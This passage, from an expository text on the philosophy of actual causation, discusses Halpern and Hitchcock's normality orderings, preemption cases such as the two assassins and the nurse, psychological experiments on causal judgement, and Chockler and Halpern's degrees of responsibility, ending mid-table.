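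In that earlier version, Halpern gave every world a number, higher for less normal worlds. He had considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world, but this had the unwelcome result that if a candidate wins an election by six votes to five and every pattern of votes is equally normal, nobody's vote is a cause of the victory.

Ranking worlds numerically makes every pair comparable, which causes trouble for bogus prevention. Halpern gave rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote in the coffee, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. The actual world contains only the antidote and the witness contains only the poison, so both have rank 1. The witness is therefore normal enough, and the antidote should count as a cause, although Halpern concluded that it was not one.

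Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this by allowing some worlds to be incomparable. One world is more normal than another if it has more typical values for some variables and no less typical values for the rest. If each world is more typical in some respect, they are incomparable unless we have a special reason to rank them. In bogus prevention, the witness is more typical than the actual world because it has no antidote, but less typical because it has poison. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so the witness is not at least as normal as the actual world and the antidote is not a cause.

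Even with the ordering, the equations alone determine what would have happened if something had been different. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open what makes a world normal. It might be how often things happen, what morality or the law requires, or how a heart or an engine is supposed to work.

### Applying the rule to the assassins

Two of the possible witnesses for Assassin's poisoning are shown here with the actual world.

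| World | A | R | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody poisons the drink, though Backup is ready | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody poisons the drink, and Backup is not ready | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Victim has an ordinary drink and no assassins are around. Poisoning someone is wrong and unusual, and so is standing ready to do it. A and R therefore have more typical values in this world than in the actual one, and B and D follow their equations. This makes the witness more normal than the actual world, so Assassin's poisoning is still a cause. Backup's readiness is still not a cause, because it already failed the definition and the normality ordering only adds a condition.

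Some readers of Halpern and Hitchcock objected that poisoning drinks is typical behaviour for assassins. Halpern and Hitchcock replied that it is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. This reply seems reasonable, but it shows that the verdict depends on whose standard of typical behaviour we use.

### How the poison depends on the antidote

In the witness for the bodyguards' story, Assistant adds no antidote, Buddy poisons the coffee and Victim dies. If adding an antidote and adding a poison are equally atypical, as seems natural, the witness is more normal than the actual world, which contains both. The antidote would then count as a cause of Victim's survival.

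Halpern and Hitchcock think that this reasoning contains a subtle mistake. What Buddy does depends on what Assistant does, so we should compare the ways in which Buddy might respond, and not just whether he adds poison. They rank three possibilities, from most to least typical:

| How Buddy behaves | Value of Q | Buddy's intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Never adds poison | 1, whatever C is | Benign |
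| Adds poison only if the antidote is there | 1 − C | Deceitful |
| Adds poison either way | 0, whatever C is | Murderous |

In the actual world, Buddy is deceitful. In the witness, he poisons coffee that contains no antidote, as a murderer would. The witness is more typical than the actual world in what Assistant does but less typical in how Buddy responds, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause.

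The same analysis gives the opposite result for Backup. The most typical behavior is never to poison the drink, and poisoning it if Assassin doesn't is less typical. In the witness for Assassin's poisoning, Backup leaves an unpoisoned drink alone, as a harmless person would. This world is more typical both in what Assassin does and in how Backup responds. The two cases therefore have different normality orderings despite having the same equations.

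We could instead represent Buddy's intentions with a three-valued variable, much as R represents Backup's readiness. To obtain a witness, we must either make Buddy murderous or have him poison the coffee when his intentions give him no reason to. Neither situation is as normal as the actual one, so the verdict is the same. Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that we can always add variables to turn an unusual pattern of dependence into an unusual value, but they don't guarantee that the new variables will correspond to anything real.

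The rule also distinguishes Assassin from the version of the lever case where each route has its own condition, on which every test in the last section's table failed. If the engineer leaves the lever alone, the train fails to arrive only if something blocks the right-hand track or the train takes neither track. Both are less normal than what happened, so the rule does not count pulling the lever as a cause of the arrival. Assassin's poisoning has a witness in which nothing abnormal happens, so the rule counts it as a cause.

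But suppose the right-hand track is usually blocked but happens to be clear today. The witness with the blocked track is now more normal than the actual world, so the rule counts the lever as a cause. Yet the train would have arrived by either track today, as before. It is hard to see why the track's condition on other days should affect what caused today's arrival.

### Better and worse causes

Halpern and Hitchcock also use normality to grade causes. An event may have several witnesses. A witness is best if no other witness for that event is more normal. The more normal an event's best witness is, compared with those of other candidate causes, the more willing we should be to call the event a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock think that when people call one event "the" cause, they are picking the one with the most normal best witness.

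When someone lights a match and starts a fire, the fire depends on both the match and the oxygen in the air. The match is a cause and the oxygen is not, because a room with oxygen and no lit match is normal, but a room without oxygen is not. If the fire starts in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen is also a cause.

Similarly, Victim's death depends on Victim's drinking the coffee. But if Victim always has a coffee at eleven, a world in which Victim leaves the cup untouched is abnormal. Every witness for the drinking is such a world, so under Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines the drinking is not a cause. Lewis would have counted it as one of the many causes that we seldom mention.

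Grading can also explain why causation seems to weaken along a chain. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a lit match ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, Lloyd's of London loses money on the insurance, and a ruined executive commits suicide. For the suicide to depend on the match, there must be rum nearby, more flammable material near the rum, an insurance policy with Lloyd's and an unstable executive. For it to depend on the financial loss, the executive need only be unstable. The best witness for the loss is therefore much more normal than the best witness for the match, so the loss is a better cause. Distance in time and the number of steps do not themselves affect the grading.

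How good a cause one person's act is can depend on how badly somebody else behaved, even when the act itself stays the same. Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob was careless and hadn't noticed the petrol, Halpern and Hitchcock treat his carelessness as less abnormal than Anne's negligence. Removing her negligence then gives the more normal witness, so her negligence is the better cause of the fire. If Bob threw the cigarette out of malice, his malice is more abnormal than her negligence, so it is the better cause.

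### A nurse with a conscientious colleague

So far, the main event has been a crime. Suppose instead, in an invented case, that a patient will die without a certain drug. A nurse gives it on time, as her duties require, and the patient lives. If she hadn't, a colleague would have given the same drug a minute later, as his duties required. Let N be 1 if the nurse gives the drug, K be 1 if her colleague does, and S be 1 if the patient survives:

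K = 1 − N

S = max(N, K)

The equations are the same as in the assassin case, with N = 1, K = 0 and S = 1. The nurse seems to have caused the patient to survive by giving the drug, just as clearly as Assassin caused Victim to die by poisoning him. But in the witness, the nurse and her colleague both neglect their duties, and the patient dies. This is less normal than what actually happened, so the rule implies that the nurse did not cause the patient to survive.

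The problem arises even without a backup. If the nurse is alone on the ward, the patient's survival depends on her giving the drug, but a world in which she withholds it is still less normal than the actual one. The rule therefore disqualifies her as a cause even though she passes the but-for test.

Halpern and Hitchcock mention a referee's worry that, on their account, a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. They reply that the concept of actual causation is useful partly because it is selective. That reply is plausible for the oxygen, which we readily treat as a background condition, but much less plausible for the drug, which we would mention first if someone asked how the patient survived.

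They give another reply for a similar example, in which a dam holds in abnormally heavy rain and saves a town from flooding. If dams typically hold, the rule seems to imply that the dam did not save the town. They suggest letting what is typical of the dam depend on the rain, since it would not be atypical for a dam to break in such weather. This reply doesn't work for the nurse's case, because the patient's illness makes it more important for her to give the drug, so failing to give it would be even less normal.

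We could change the ordering so that doing nothing is always more normal than acting. The witness would then be more normal than the actual world, and the nurse would count as a cause of the patient's survival. But suppose that on another day she fails to give another patient the drug, and the patient dies. For her omission to be a cause, the witness would have to be a world in which she gives the drug. The new ordering makes that world less normal than the actual one, so her omission would not count as a cause of the death.

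Halpern's earlier paper suggests a way to get both verdicts. Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors, and the model includes variables for which doctor the hospital assigns to him. Lower ranks are more normal:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| The hospital assigns no doctor to Billy, and no doctor treats him | 0 |
| The hospital assigns one doctor, who treats him | 1 |
| The hospital assigns one doctor, but no doctor treats him | 2 |
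| The hospital assigns one doctor, but a different one treats him | 3 |

If the assigned doctor forgets to treat Billy, the actual world has rank 2. The witness for this doctor's omission has rank 1, so the omission caused Billy to stay ill. The witness for each of the other 99 doctors' omissions has rank 3, so those omissions are not causes. If the assigned doctor does treat Billy, the actual world has rank 1. A world with no assignment and no treatment has rank 0, so it can serve as a witness, and the treatment caused Billy to recover.

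To apply this to the nurse, we would suppose that neither she nor her colleague was responsible for the patient. This new witness works only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern may give the unassigned world rank 0 because most doctors normally have nothing to do with most people, but hospitals do not normally leave a seriously ill patient with nobody in charge. If the ward always assigns two nurses to each patient, the new witness fails too.

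Hitchcock's 2007 proposal does better here because his defaults are what happens when nothing intervenes, not what people ought to do. The default is for both the nurse and her colleague to do nothing. If the nurse does nothing, her colleague gives the drug, and nothing in the network explains this deviant act. The network is therefore not self-contained, so the nurse's giving the drug is a cause under the active-route test. But this kind of default is less useful for omissions, where people seem to care about who was supposed to act.

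### Whether causation depends on our norms

Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to object that their account makes causation subjective, since people disagree about what is normal. If we rank worlds by moral rules or laws, causation will also depend on values and social institutions. But whether Assassin's poison killed Victim seems to be a question of toxicology.

They reply to these critics that the objectivity is in the equations rather than in judgements of actual causation, which are mainly for assigning responsibility afterwards. Hitchcock had already argued in 2007 that we can let practical considerations influence these judgements without giving up the objectivity of causation in general.

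They also claim an advantage in explaining disagreement. Suppose a neighbour fails to water someone's flowers in hot weather, and they die. Philosophers agree on the equations but not on whether the neighbour's failure was a cause:

- Some deny that omissions are ever causes. They can treat the neighbour's watering the flowers as less normal than not watering them.
- Some think that such omissions are always causes. They can treat watering the flowers as at least as normal as not watering them, and no less normal than cool weather.
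- Some give omissions a secondary status. They can allow the neighbour's watering the flowers as a witness but rank it well below cool weather.
- Some think it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. They can rank watering the flowers higher if the neighbour had promised to do it.

If we can choose a normality ordering to fit any opinion, the account's fit with our opinion about Assassin is little evidence for it. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that we can defend or criticise orderings on rational grounds, and that a lawyer who relied on one in court would have to argue for it. But the nurse's case shows how hard it can be to find a principled ordering that gives all the verdicts we want.

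It is also harder to accept a role for norms in killings than in omissions. In a variant of the assassins' story, Assassin is an executioner carrying out a lawful sentence, and Backup is an official whom the law requires to step in if necessary. If we rank worlds by what the law requires, the witness, in which both officials disobey and the prisoner lives, is less normal than the actual world, so by the rule the executioner did not cause the death. If we add that killing is still morally wrong, the worlds may become incomparable, but the witness still fails the rule. Yet the poison, the dose and the prisoner's body could be the same as in the original story. A change in the law could make the killing permissible, but it shouldn't change whether the poisoning caused the death.

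### Missing variables

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reject the normality ordering in *Cause without Default* (2017). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they argue that the alleged pairs of isomorphic models arise because at least one model in each pair is poor. Some poor models include possibilities that we don't take seriously, such as the Queen's watering someone's flowers. Others are "impoverished", because they lack the variables needed to represent the essential structure of the case. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also criticises the arguments for adding such an ordering.

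Halpern and Hitchcock give this diagnosis some support in a footnote about bogus prevention. They suggest another solution, which they call "arguably preferable", that doesn't use normality. We add a variable for whether the antidote actually neutralises any poison. Call it X:

X = (1 − Q) × C

V = max(Q, X)

The antidote neutralises poison only if the coffee contains both, and Victim survives if the coffee is free of poison or the antidote neutralises it. In the story the coffee contains no poison (Q = 1), so no poison is neutralised (X = 0). To make Victim's survival depend on the antidote, we must suppose that the coffee contains poison. But AC2(b) then lets us return X to its actual value of 0, and Victim dies despite the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause.

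These are also the equations for the backup assassin, with Q in place of A, C in place of R, and X in place of B. Bodyguard's antidote corresponds to Backup's readiness. It would have mattered if something else had been different, but it never took effect. Once we represent that fact, bogus prevention no longer has the same model as the forest fire, and the 2005 definition gives the right verdict without appeal to norms.

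The same variable doesn't solve the bodyguards' case. There Buddy poisoned the coffee and the antidote neutralised the poison, so X is 1. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, X falls to 0 and Victim dies, so the antidote still counts as a cause. Adding a variable for Buddy's intentions doesn't help by itself, because we can still hold the poison fixed. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, describes Blanchard and Schaffer as claiming to solve key instances of the problem, and bogus prevention may be their best example. For the bodyguards, Blanchard and Schaffer would need some other missing variable or a reason to reject the common verdict.

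Blanchard and Schaffer argue that norms seem to matter because, when something unusual happens, we easily imagine the usual thing happening instead, and this biases our causal judgements. On this view, norms affect how readily we notice a cause, not whether it is one. This would explain why we blame the match before the oxygen. The view also lets us say that the nurse saved the patient and the executioner killed the prisoner, since neither verdict then depends on what is normal.

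### What claims about actual causes are for

We might hope to settle whether norms belong in the concept by asking what we use it for. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, argues that an important purpose of causal concepts is to tell us where to intervene, and that a single concept of actual causation doesn't do this well enough. He distinguishes three, each broader than the one before:

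- **A total cause** passes the but-for test. To prevent the outcome, it is enough to prevent the cause.
- **A path-changing cause** passes the test when we freeze other variables at their actual values. If it is not also a total cause, preventing it is not enough, and we must also stop whatever would take its place.
- **A contributing cause** may pass only when we give other variables non-actual values. To prevent an outcome with several such causes, we may have to intervene on each of them separately.

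Assassin's poisoning is a path-changing cause but not a total one, since preventing it would only change which assassin kills Victim. Simply saying that Assassin caused the death leaves this out, so Fischer's distinction is more explicit. He also uses it to explain cases where two events both seem to be causes but differ in an important way, such as the orders of the major and the sergeant.

But his distinction doesn't separate Assassin from the bodyguards. Assistant's antidote is also a path-changing cause, since someone who wanted Victim dead would have to remove the antidote and make sure Buddy still added the poison. In the simple model of bogus prevention, the antidote is a contributing cause. If causal claims only describe how to prevent outcomes, we have no reason to treat the poisoning and the antidote differently.

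Hitchcock has argued, partly with the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe, that claims about what caused an outcome usually identify suitable targets for corrective action. For that purpose, it makes sense to take norms into account. After a murder, we want to know whose behaviour to change, and Assassin's is an obvious candidate. After the bodyguards' trick, Victim is unharmed, so there is no bad outcome to correct.

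This purpose fits blame better than credit. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, whose view Halpern and Hitchcock also cite, suggests that we look for dependence relations that carry over to other situations. Hospital staff who want to save the next patient need to know that the drug worked, even if everyone on the ward did what they were supposed to do.

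## How people judge preemption and norm violations in experiments

So far, most of the verdicts on these cases have come from philosophers. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have put similar cases to people who have no theory of causation to defend. Their results bear on two claims used in earlier arguments: that people call the preempting event, but not the backup, a cause, and that norms affect people's judgements of causation.

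### Two balls and a gate

When people read about Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, they generally count her throw as a cause of the bottle breaking, but not his. Rose, Sievers and Nichols, in *Cause and Burn*, cite studies by Shultz, Mandel, and Walsh and Sloman as evidence. But a written story has to mention that Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, which may prompt readers to consider a possibility they would otherwise have ignored.

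In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by using animated clips of colliding balls, so that viewers had to work out for themselves what would have happened. In one experiment, 41 people recruited online watched 32 clips in which two balls might affect whether a target ball went through a gate. They watched each clip three times, then rated how responsible each of the two balls was for the result on separate sliders from "not at all" to "very much". A later version that asked whether each ball "caused" or "prevented" the result produced very similar ratings.

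In the preemption clip, the target is at rest in front of the gate, and the first ball knocks it through a moment before the second would have. Nearly everyone rated the first ball close to the maximum and the second at zero. People agreed less about a clip in which both balls hit the target at once and either alone would have been enough. Most gave each ball either about 50 out of 100 or the full 100. This fits Lewis's view that opinion is much clearer about preemption than about symmetric overdetermination.

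### Dependence of "whether" and of "how"

To explain the ratings, Gerstenberg and colleagues suppose that people run a rough physical simulation in their heads and use it to answer several questions about each ball:

- If we removed the ball, would the target still go through the gate? This is the but-for test.
- If we moved the ball slightly at the start, would the target go through at a different time or place? This is close to Lewis's notion of influence.
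- If we removed the other ball, would this one make the difference between the target's going through and missing? This is dependence under a contingency.

Call the answers W (for "whether"), H (for "how") and S (for "sufficient"). W and S are probabilities, because people are unsure how the balls would have moved, and H is either 0 or 1. There is also a preliminary test, M, the probability that removing the ball would have changed at least the exact time or place of the result. With the weights that best fit the data, a ball's predicted rating is

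11.0 + M × (29.0 × W + 25.3 × H + 32.0 × S)

The model's predictions using only W correlated with the average ratings at 0.61. Adding H raised the correlation to 0.82, and then adding S raised it to 0.87. The but-for test alone therefore predicts people's judgments of these clips poorly, though people do take it into account.

For the first ball in the preemption clip, M, H and S are all 1, and W is 0.23 because the second ball might have missed, so the predicted rating is about 75. For the second ball, M is 0, so the prediction is 11. The model correctly predicts a higher rating for the first ball, but 75 is well below the ratings people gave and not much above the 68 it predicts for each ball when both hit at once. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that preemption is a problem for the model. In other clips, people give a ball a lower rating if the target would have gone through without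 it, but they don't do so here.

Another of the group's experiments shows that people take some objects into account even when those objects had no effect, so they may not ignore the second ball merely because it never touched the target. In the experiment, 82 people watched clips in which one ball hits another and sends it through the gate. In one clip, a brick would have blocked the struck ball's original path. In a matching clip, the balls move in exactly the same way, but the brick is elsewhere and the struck ball would have entered the gate anyway. Nothing touches the brick in either clip. People said that the collision caused the ball to go through in the first clip, but mostly denied it in the matching one.

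The matching clip resembles the case of the train and the lever, because the ball was already on its way to the gate and the collision only changed its route. In the preemption clip the target was at rest, so something had to set it in motion. People seem to treat these cases differently even though the outcome would have occurred anyway in both, and many philosophers wanted a theory to explain that difference. The difference was slightly smaller among people who judged causation before answering the counterfactual questions. They rated the collision in the matching clip somewhat higher than people who answered those questions first.

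Gerstenberg and colleagues tentatively suggest that people leave out a backup only if it was a potential cause of the same outcome. The brick was a potential obstacle, so people don't leave it out. This suggestion would give the right answer for Assassin, but it needs an account of when something is a potential cause.

The original model also fails when the capsules are identical, because removing Assassin then changes nothing about the death. M is 0, and Assassin gets the same low rating as Backup. In a footnote, Gerstenberg and colleagues say the model would have to allow for removing several causes at once to handle causes that make no difference even to the details of an outcome.

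### Stories about mechanisms and killers

Experiments have given conflicting results about how much a physical connection matters. In 1982, Shultz ran experiments with adults and children from different cultures and concluded that people rely mainly on whether there is a plausible mechanism. Walsh and Sloman found that people prefer to say "cause" when a continuous process links the cause to the effect. But physical connection made no difference in Chang's 2009 experiments, which Gerstenberg and colleagues describe. A toy train ran into a house of cards, either because someone had pushed it or because someone had opened a gate in front of it. In some versions a second train was coming from the other side, so the cards would have fallen anyway. People gave higher ratings when the collapse depended on the person's action, whether that was pushing the train or opening the gate.

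*Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo 2010) offers a way to reconcile such findings. People attend mostly to dependence when they understand an event in terms of goals or functions, but to both dependence and physical connections when they understand it mechanically. Assassin means Victim to die, so on this view people should care less about how the poison reached Victim than they would if it had got into the cup by accident. If so, it is more surprising that philosophers are so confident that Assassin causes the death, since Assassin's act makes no difference to whether Victim dies.

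*Causal Selection and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Jiménez-Leal, 2013) describes an experiment in which 72 students at the University of Warwick read a story about two assassins. One poisons a criminal's drink with something that takes an hour to act. Before it does, the other runs the criminal's car off the road, and he dies when the car explodes. The experiment follows earlier ones by Mandel, who found that people answer causal and counterfactual questions differently. They picked something sufficient for the outcome in the circumstances when asked for its cause, but something necessary for it when asked what would have had to be different to undo it. Someone could consistently say that the crash killed the criminal but that he would have lived if he had stayed out of crime.

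Mandel concluded that causal and counterfactual reasoning work independently. Jiménez-Leal objects that Mandel's causal questions concerned a particular event, while his counterfactual questions concerned the outcome of the whole situation. He reports versions of the task in which the two kinds of answer no longer diverge. This is similar to the dispute over fragile events, because whether the death depends on the crash varies with whether we mean death by explosion or death of any kind.

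Spellman and Kincannon (2001), in *The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning*, draw the more limited conclusion that but-for reasoning can't be the basis of all causal judgements. Cases with several sufficient causes show this, but making a counterfactual judgement can still affect a later causal one.

In the clips and stories about preemption, the backup process has usually already started. Billy has thrown his rock, the second ball is rolling, and the poison is in the criminal's body. But Backup never does anything to Victim. People are probably no more inclined to call Backup's mere readiness a cause than a rock in flight, but ratings of these cases don't directly test that.

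### The professor and the pens

The best-known experiment on norms is in Knobe and Fraser's *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One day Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to take an important message and has no pens left.

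If either the professor or the assistant had left a pen, the receptionist would have had one, so the problem depends equally on both. Yet on a scale from −3 to +3, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a weaker effect.

The effect also applies to what people fail to do. In a case that Rose and colleagues take from a 2013 study by Clarke and others, Greta and Rachel are driving towards the same junction. Greta has a green light, and Rachel hasn't noticed that hers is red. Neither brakes, and they collide. People were more inclined to call Rachel's failure to brake a cause of the collision than Greta's. This supports philosophers who think that norms help determine which omissions are causes.

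*Causal Superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments in which people saw an agent as less of a cause when another agent had violated a norm. The assistant may therefore have scored low partly because the professor broke a rule.

### When both events are needed and when either is enough

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, showed that breaking a rule can make someone seem more or less of a cause, depending on how the events combine. When an outcome needs two events, people rate an event as more of a cause if it is abnormal, for example because it breaks a rule, but they rate it as less of a cause if either event would have been enough.

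Icard and colleagues explain both effects by supposing that people sometimes imagine the event not happening and sometimes imagine it happening, and that they are more likely to imagine what is normal. When they imagine it absent, they check whether it was necessary. When they imagine it present, they check whether it was sufficient. The strength of a cause is

(1 − p) × N + p × S

Here p is the probability of imagining the event happening, which is lower for abnormal events. N is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the event, with everything else as it actually was, and 0 otherwise. S is the probability that the outcome would happen given the event, when other events can vary according to how normal they are.

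Suppose, using invented numbers, that a permitted action has a probability of 0.9 and a forbidden one 0.1. In the original story, the problem occurs only if both people take a pen, so N is 1 and S is the probability that the other person takes one. The strength is 0.99 for the professor (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 0.19 for the assistant (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1). If taking either pen would have been enough to cause the problem, N is 0 and S is 1, so the strength is just p.

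| | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, both permitted | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Both needed, professor forbidden | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Either enough, both permitted | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Either enough, professor forbidden | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The second row matches the pattern in Knobe and Fraser's results. Forbidding the professor to take pens lowers the assistant's score from 0.91 in the first row to 0.19 in the second, which matches the effect that Kominsky and colleagues found. The last row shows why a forbidden act can be a weaker cause than a permitted one. Halpern and Hitchcock's grading by the normality of the best witness doesn't explain this, because when either event is enough for the outcome, both have the same witness, in which neither happens.

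However, the formula doesn't distinguish the two assassins. Victim would have died without Assassin's poisoning, so N is 0. Victim is certain to die if Assassin acts, so S is 1, and the strength of the poisoning is p. The same reasoning applies to Backup's readiness, so if the poisoning and the readiness are equally abnormal, they get the same low score. A lawful executioner with an official in reserve would score higher than Assassin merely because an execution is less abnormal than a murder.

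The formula could still explain causal selection, the process by which people single out some causes as more important than others, but we need another theory to determine which events are candidates. We also need one for a newer kind of model, which rates an event by how closely it correlates with the outcome across the alternatives people imagine. Victim dies if Assassin acts or Backup is ready, so the two events correlate equally with the death if they are equally likely. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues) compares rival models of causal selection and counterfactual inference by asking the same people for both kinds of judgement.

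### Why norms affect the ratings

Icard and colleagues favour the explanation that norms affect which alternatives come to mind. When someone breaks a rule, we readily imagine them keeping it and notice what would have followed. Rose and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Phillips, Luguri and Knobe in which people's ratings of the professor were linked to how far they agreed that things would have been different if the professor had not taken a pen. That agreement statistically accounted for part of the rule's effect on the ratings.

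Some older experiments seem to count against this explanation. Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, asked some people to think about what a person could have done to change an outcome, and others to think about what the person had done that led to it. Across three experiments, the two instructions did not reliably differ in their effect on causal judgements. If alternatives matter so much, we might expect people's judgements to change when they are told to think about them. But people may consider alternatives without being told to. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Eye-Tracking Causality*, recorded where people looked while they watched clips of colliding balls. Those who had to judge whether one ball caused the other to go through a gate looked along the path that the other would have taken without the collision, although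 nobody had mentioned counterfactuals to them. People who only had to judge the actual outcome mostly followed the ball.

Others suspect that people take "Who caused the problem?" to mean "Who is to blame?" Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How Prescriptive Norms Influence Causal Inferences*, defended this view with five experiments. They argued that ratings depend not only on whether an agent broke a norm but also on mitigating factors, such as whether the agent knew about the norm or acted intentionally. These factors matter for blame, but it is hard to see why they should matter for whether taking a pen left the receptionist without one.

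If people were reporting only blame, though, norms should have no such effect when there is nobody to blame. Kominsky and Phillips, whom Rose and colleagues quote, concluded in 2019 that the effect holds for different kinds of cause and norm, and so doesn't come from a special way of thinking about morality or intentional agents. Blame also doesn't easily explain why people give abnormal events lower ratings when either event is enough for the outcome. Someone who breaks a rule doesn't usually become less blameworthy because another person's permitted act would have led to the same result.

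Norms may also distort causal judgement. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* reports five preregistered experiments with a total of 2,688 participants. People rated agents as more causal when they had broken a norm unrelated to the outcome, or a silly, poorly justified one. In the pen story, the rule concerns the pens, so imagining that the professor obeyed it also removes the problem. But imagining that an agent obeyed an unrelated norm need not change the outcome. A blame-based explanation also has to account for why breaking a silly norm makes someone more to blame for an unrelated result.

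These findings are the best evidence for the bias explanation, but a general tendency to blame rule-breakers doesn't explain why abnormal events sometimes get lower ratings. People may both imagine some alternatives more readily than others and exaggerate the causal role of anyone who has done something wrong.

### From average ratings to a definition

None of these explanations settles whether normality belongs in the concept of causation. Halpern and Hitchcock say that experiments support including normality in an account of causation, but they distinguish the factors that do affect our judgements from those that should. If norms work entirely by changing which alternatives come to mind, Halpern and Hitchcock could take this as evidence that normality belongs in the concept, while Blanchard and Schaffer could take it as evidence that norms make some causes easier to notice. To choose between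 these interpretations, we would need to know whether people would stand by their judgements after thinking about what had influenced them.

Average ratings are also difficult to compare with a yes-or-no definition. The assistant's score of −1.2 seems to mean that people didn't think taking a pen was a cause, although it passes the but-for test. But, as with some of Northcott's cases, they may have thought it was one of the causes and rejected the statement because they saw the professor as the main one. A definition of "a cause" doesn't have to explain why people single out one cause as "the cause".

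An average can also represent a view that few people hold. In one clip, a ball knocks another ball out of the way, which lets the target through the gate without the first ball touching it. Gerstenberg and colleagues found that one group of people gave the first ball almost no responsibility and another group gave it a great deal. The average falls between them, so a theory that predicted it exactly would describe neither group. In the preemption clip, almost everyone gave similar answers, so the average is a fair summary of what people think.

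The choice of verb also affects people's judgments. Rose and colleagues asked 152 people about Jane, who forgets her sunscreen and gets burned at the beach. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the statement that the lack of sunscreen "caused Jane's skin to burn" 5.66 on average, but the statement that it "burned Jane's skin" only 4.46. For the same statements about the sun, the averages were 5.88 and 6.06. Other verbs, such as "crack" and "melt", showed a similar pattern. People seem to accept "cause" for mere dependence, but to use more specific verbs for something closer to production. If so, people may be confident that Assassin caused Victim's death partly because they think that Assassin poisoned Victim, which is true whatever Backup would have done.

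## Degrees of responsibility, and the backup case in law and ethics

People in the experiments rated causes on a scale, but most of the definitions in earlier sections only tell us whether an event was a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the Halpern–Pearl definition into a scale from 0 to 1. An event that is not a cause of an outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is

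1/(N + 1)

where N is the least number of changes we have to make to the situation before the outcome depends on the event.

Suppose that Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five people had voted for Mr G instead, the result would have been 6–5 and each of Mr B's six votes would have been decisive. N, the number of changes needed to make a vote decisive, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5+1), or 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, N is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1. If lightning and a match are both present and either alone would burn down the forest, one has to be removed before the fire depends on the other, so N is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. These degrees are not shares of a whole, since all six winning voters in the 6–5 election have a degree of 1.

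In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) admits the measure is naive and considers some refinements. Suppose one voter controls a block of 8 votes, another controls a block of 3, and both back Mr B. If the larger block can split, the smaller one has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a 4–4 split would make its 3 votes decisive. Its degree would still be 1/2 if it had one vote and the larger block had 1,000. Halpern suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make an event decisive. Only three of the eight possible changes to the larger block's vote would make the smaller block decisive, which would lower its degree to 3/8.

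Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, make a related criticism. Suppose players 1 and 3 could have changed an outcome together, and so could players 2 and 3. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value, which averages what each player adds to a group over all the orders in which the players might join it. That gives player 3 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

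### Assassin's degree of responsibility

Assassin's degree of responsibility depends on what we count as a change. In their formal definition, Chockler and Halpern count only variables whose values in the contingency differ from their actual values. We make the death depend on Assassin by holding B at 0, but B is already 0, so the number of changes, N, is 0. Assassin's degree is therefore 1, the same as for a killer with no backup. Backup's readiness is not a cause, so its degree is 0.

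Other remarks in the same paper imply a degree below 1. After the definition, Chockler and Halpern add that the degree is 1 if changing the event alone would change the outcome, and strictly between 0 and 1 for other causes. Victim would have died without Assassin, so this remark implies that Assassin's degree is below 1. Their introduction also gives Suzy a degree of 1/2 for breaking the bottle. But when they work through her case with variables for whose rock hits, they apply the formal clause and get 1. Assassin's degree is therefore 1, because the formal clause is the definition and the remark is a loose summary that overlooks preemption.

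Chockler and Halpern have a reason for considering 1/2. To get 1 for Suzy, we have to suppose that she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly accurate rock misses. If we refuse to consider such odd settings, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, and that one change lowers her degree to 1/2. Likewise, if we refuse to suppose that a ready Backup would leave a clean cup alone, we have to set R to 0, and Assassin's degree falls to 1/2. In his later version, Halpern allows only settings at least as normal as what happened. On the ordering that he and Hitchcock proposed for the assassins, leaving a drink unpoisoned is normal even for Backup, so Assassin's degree goes back up to 1.

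The 2015 definition needs a different count because under it we can only hold other variables fixed, not change them. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) divide 1 by the number of variables that are either in the cause or held fixed. In Assassin these are A and B, so the degree of responsibility is 1/2.

| Event | 2004 clause | 2004 clause without odd settings | Count for the 2015 definition |
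|---|---|---|---|
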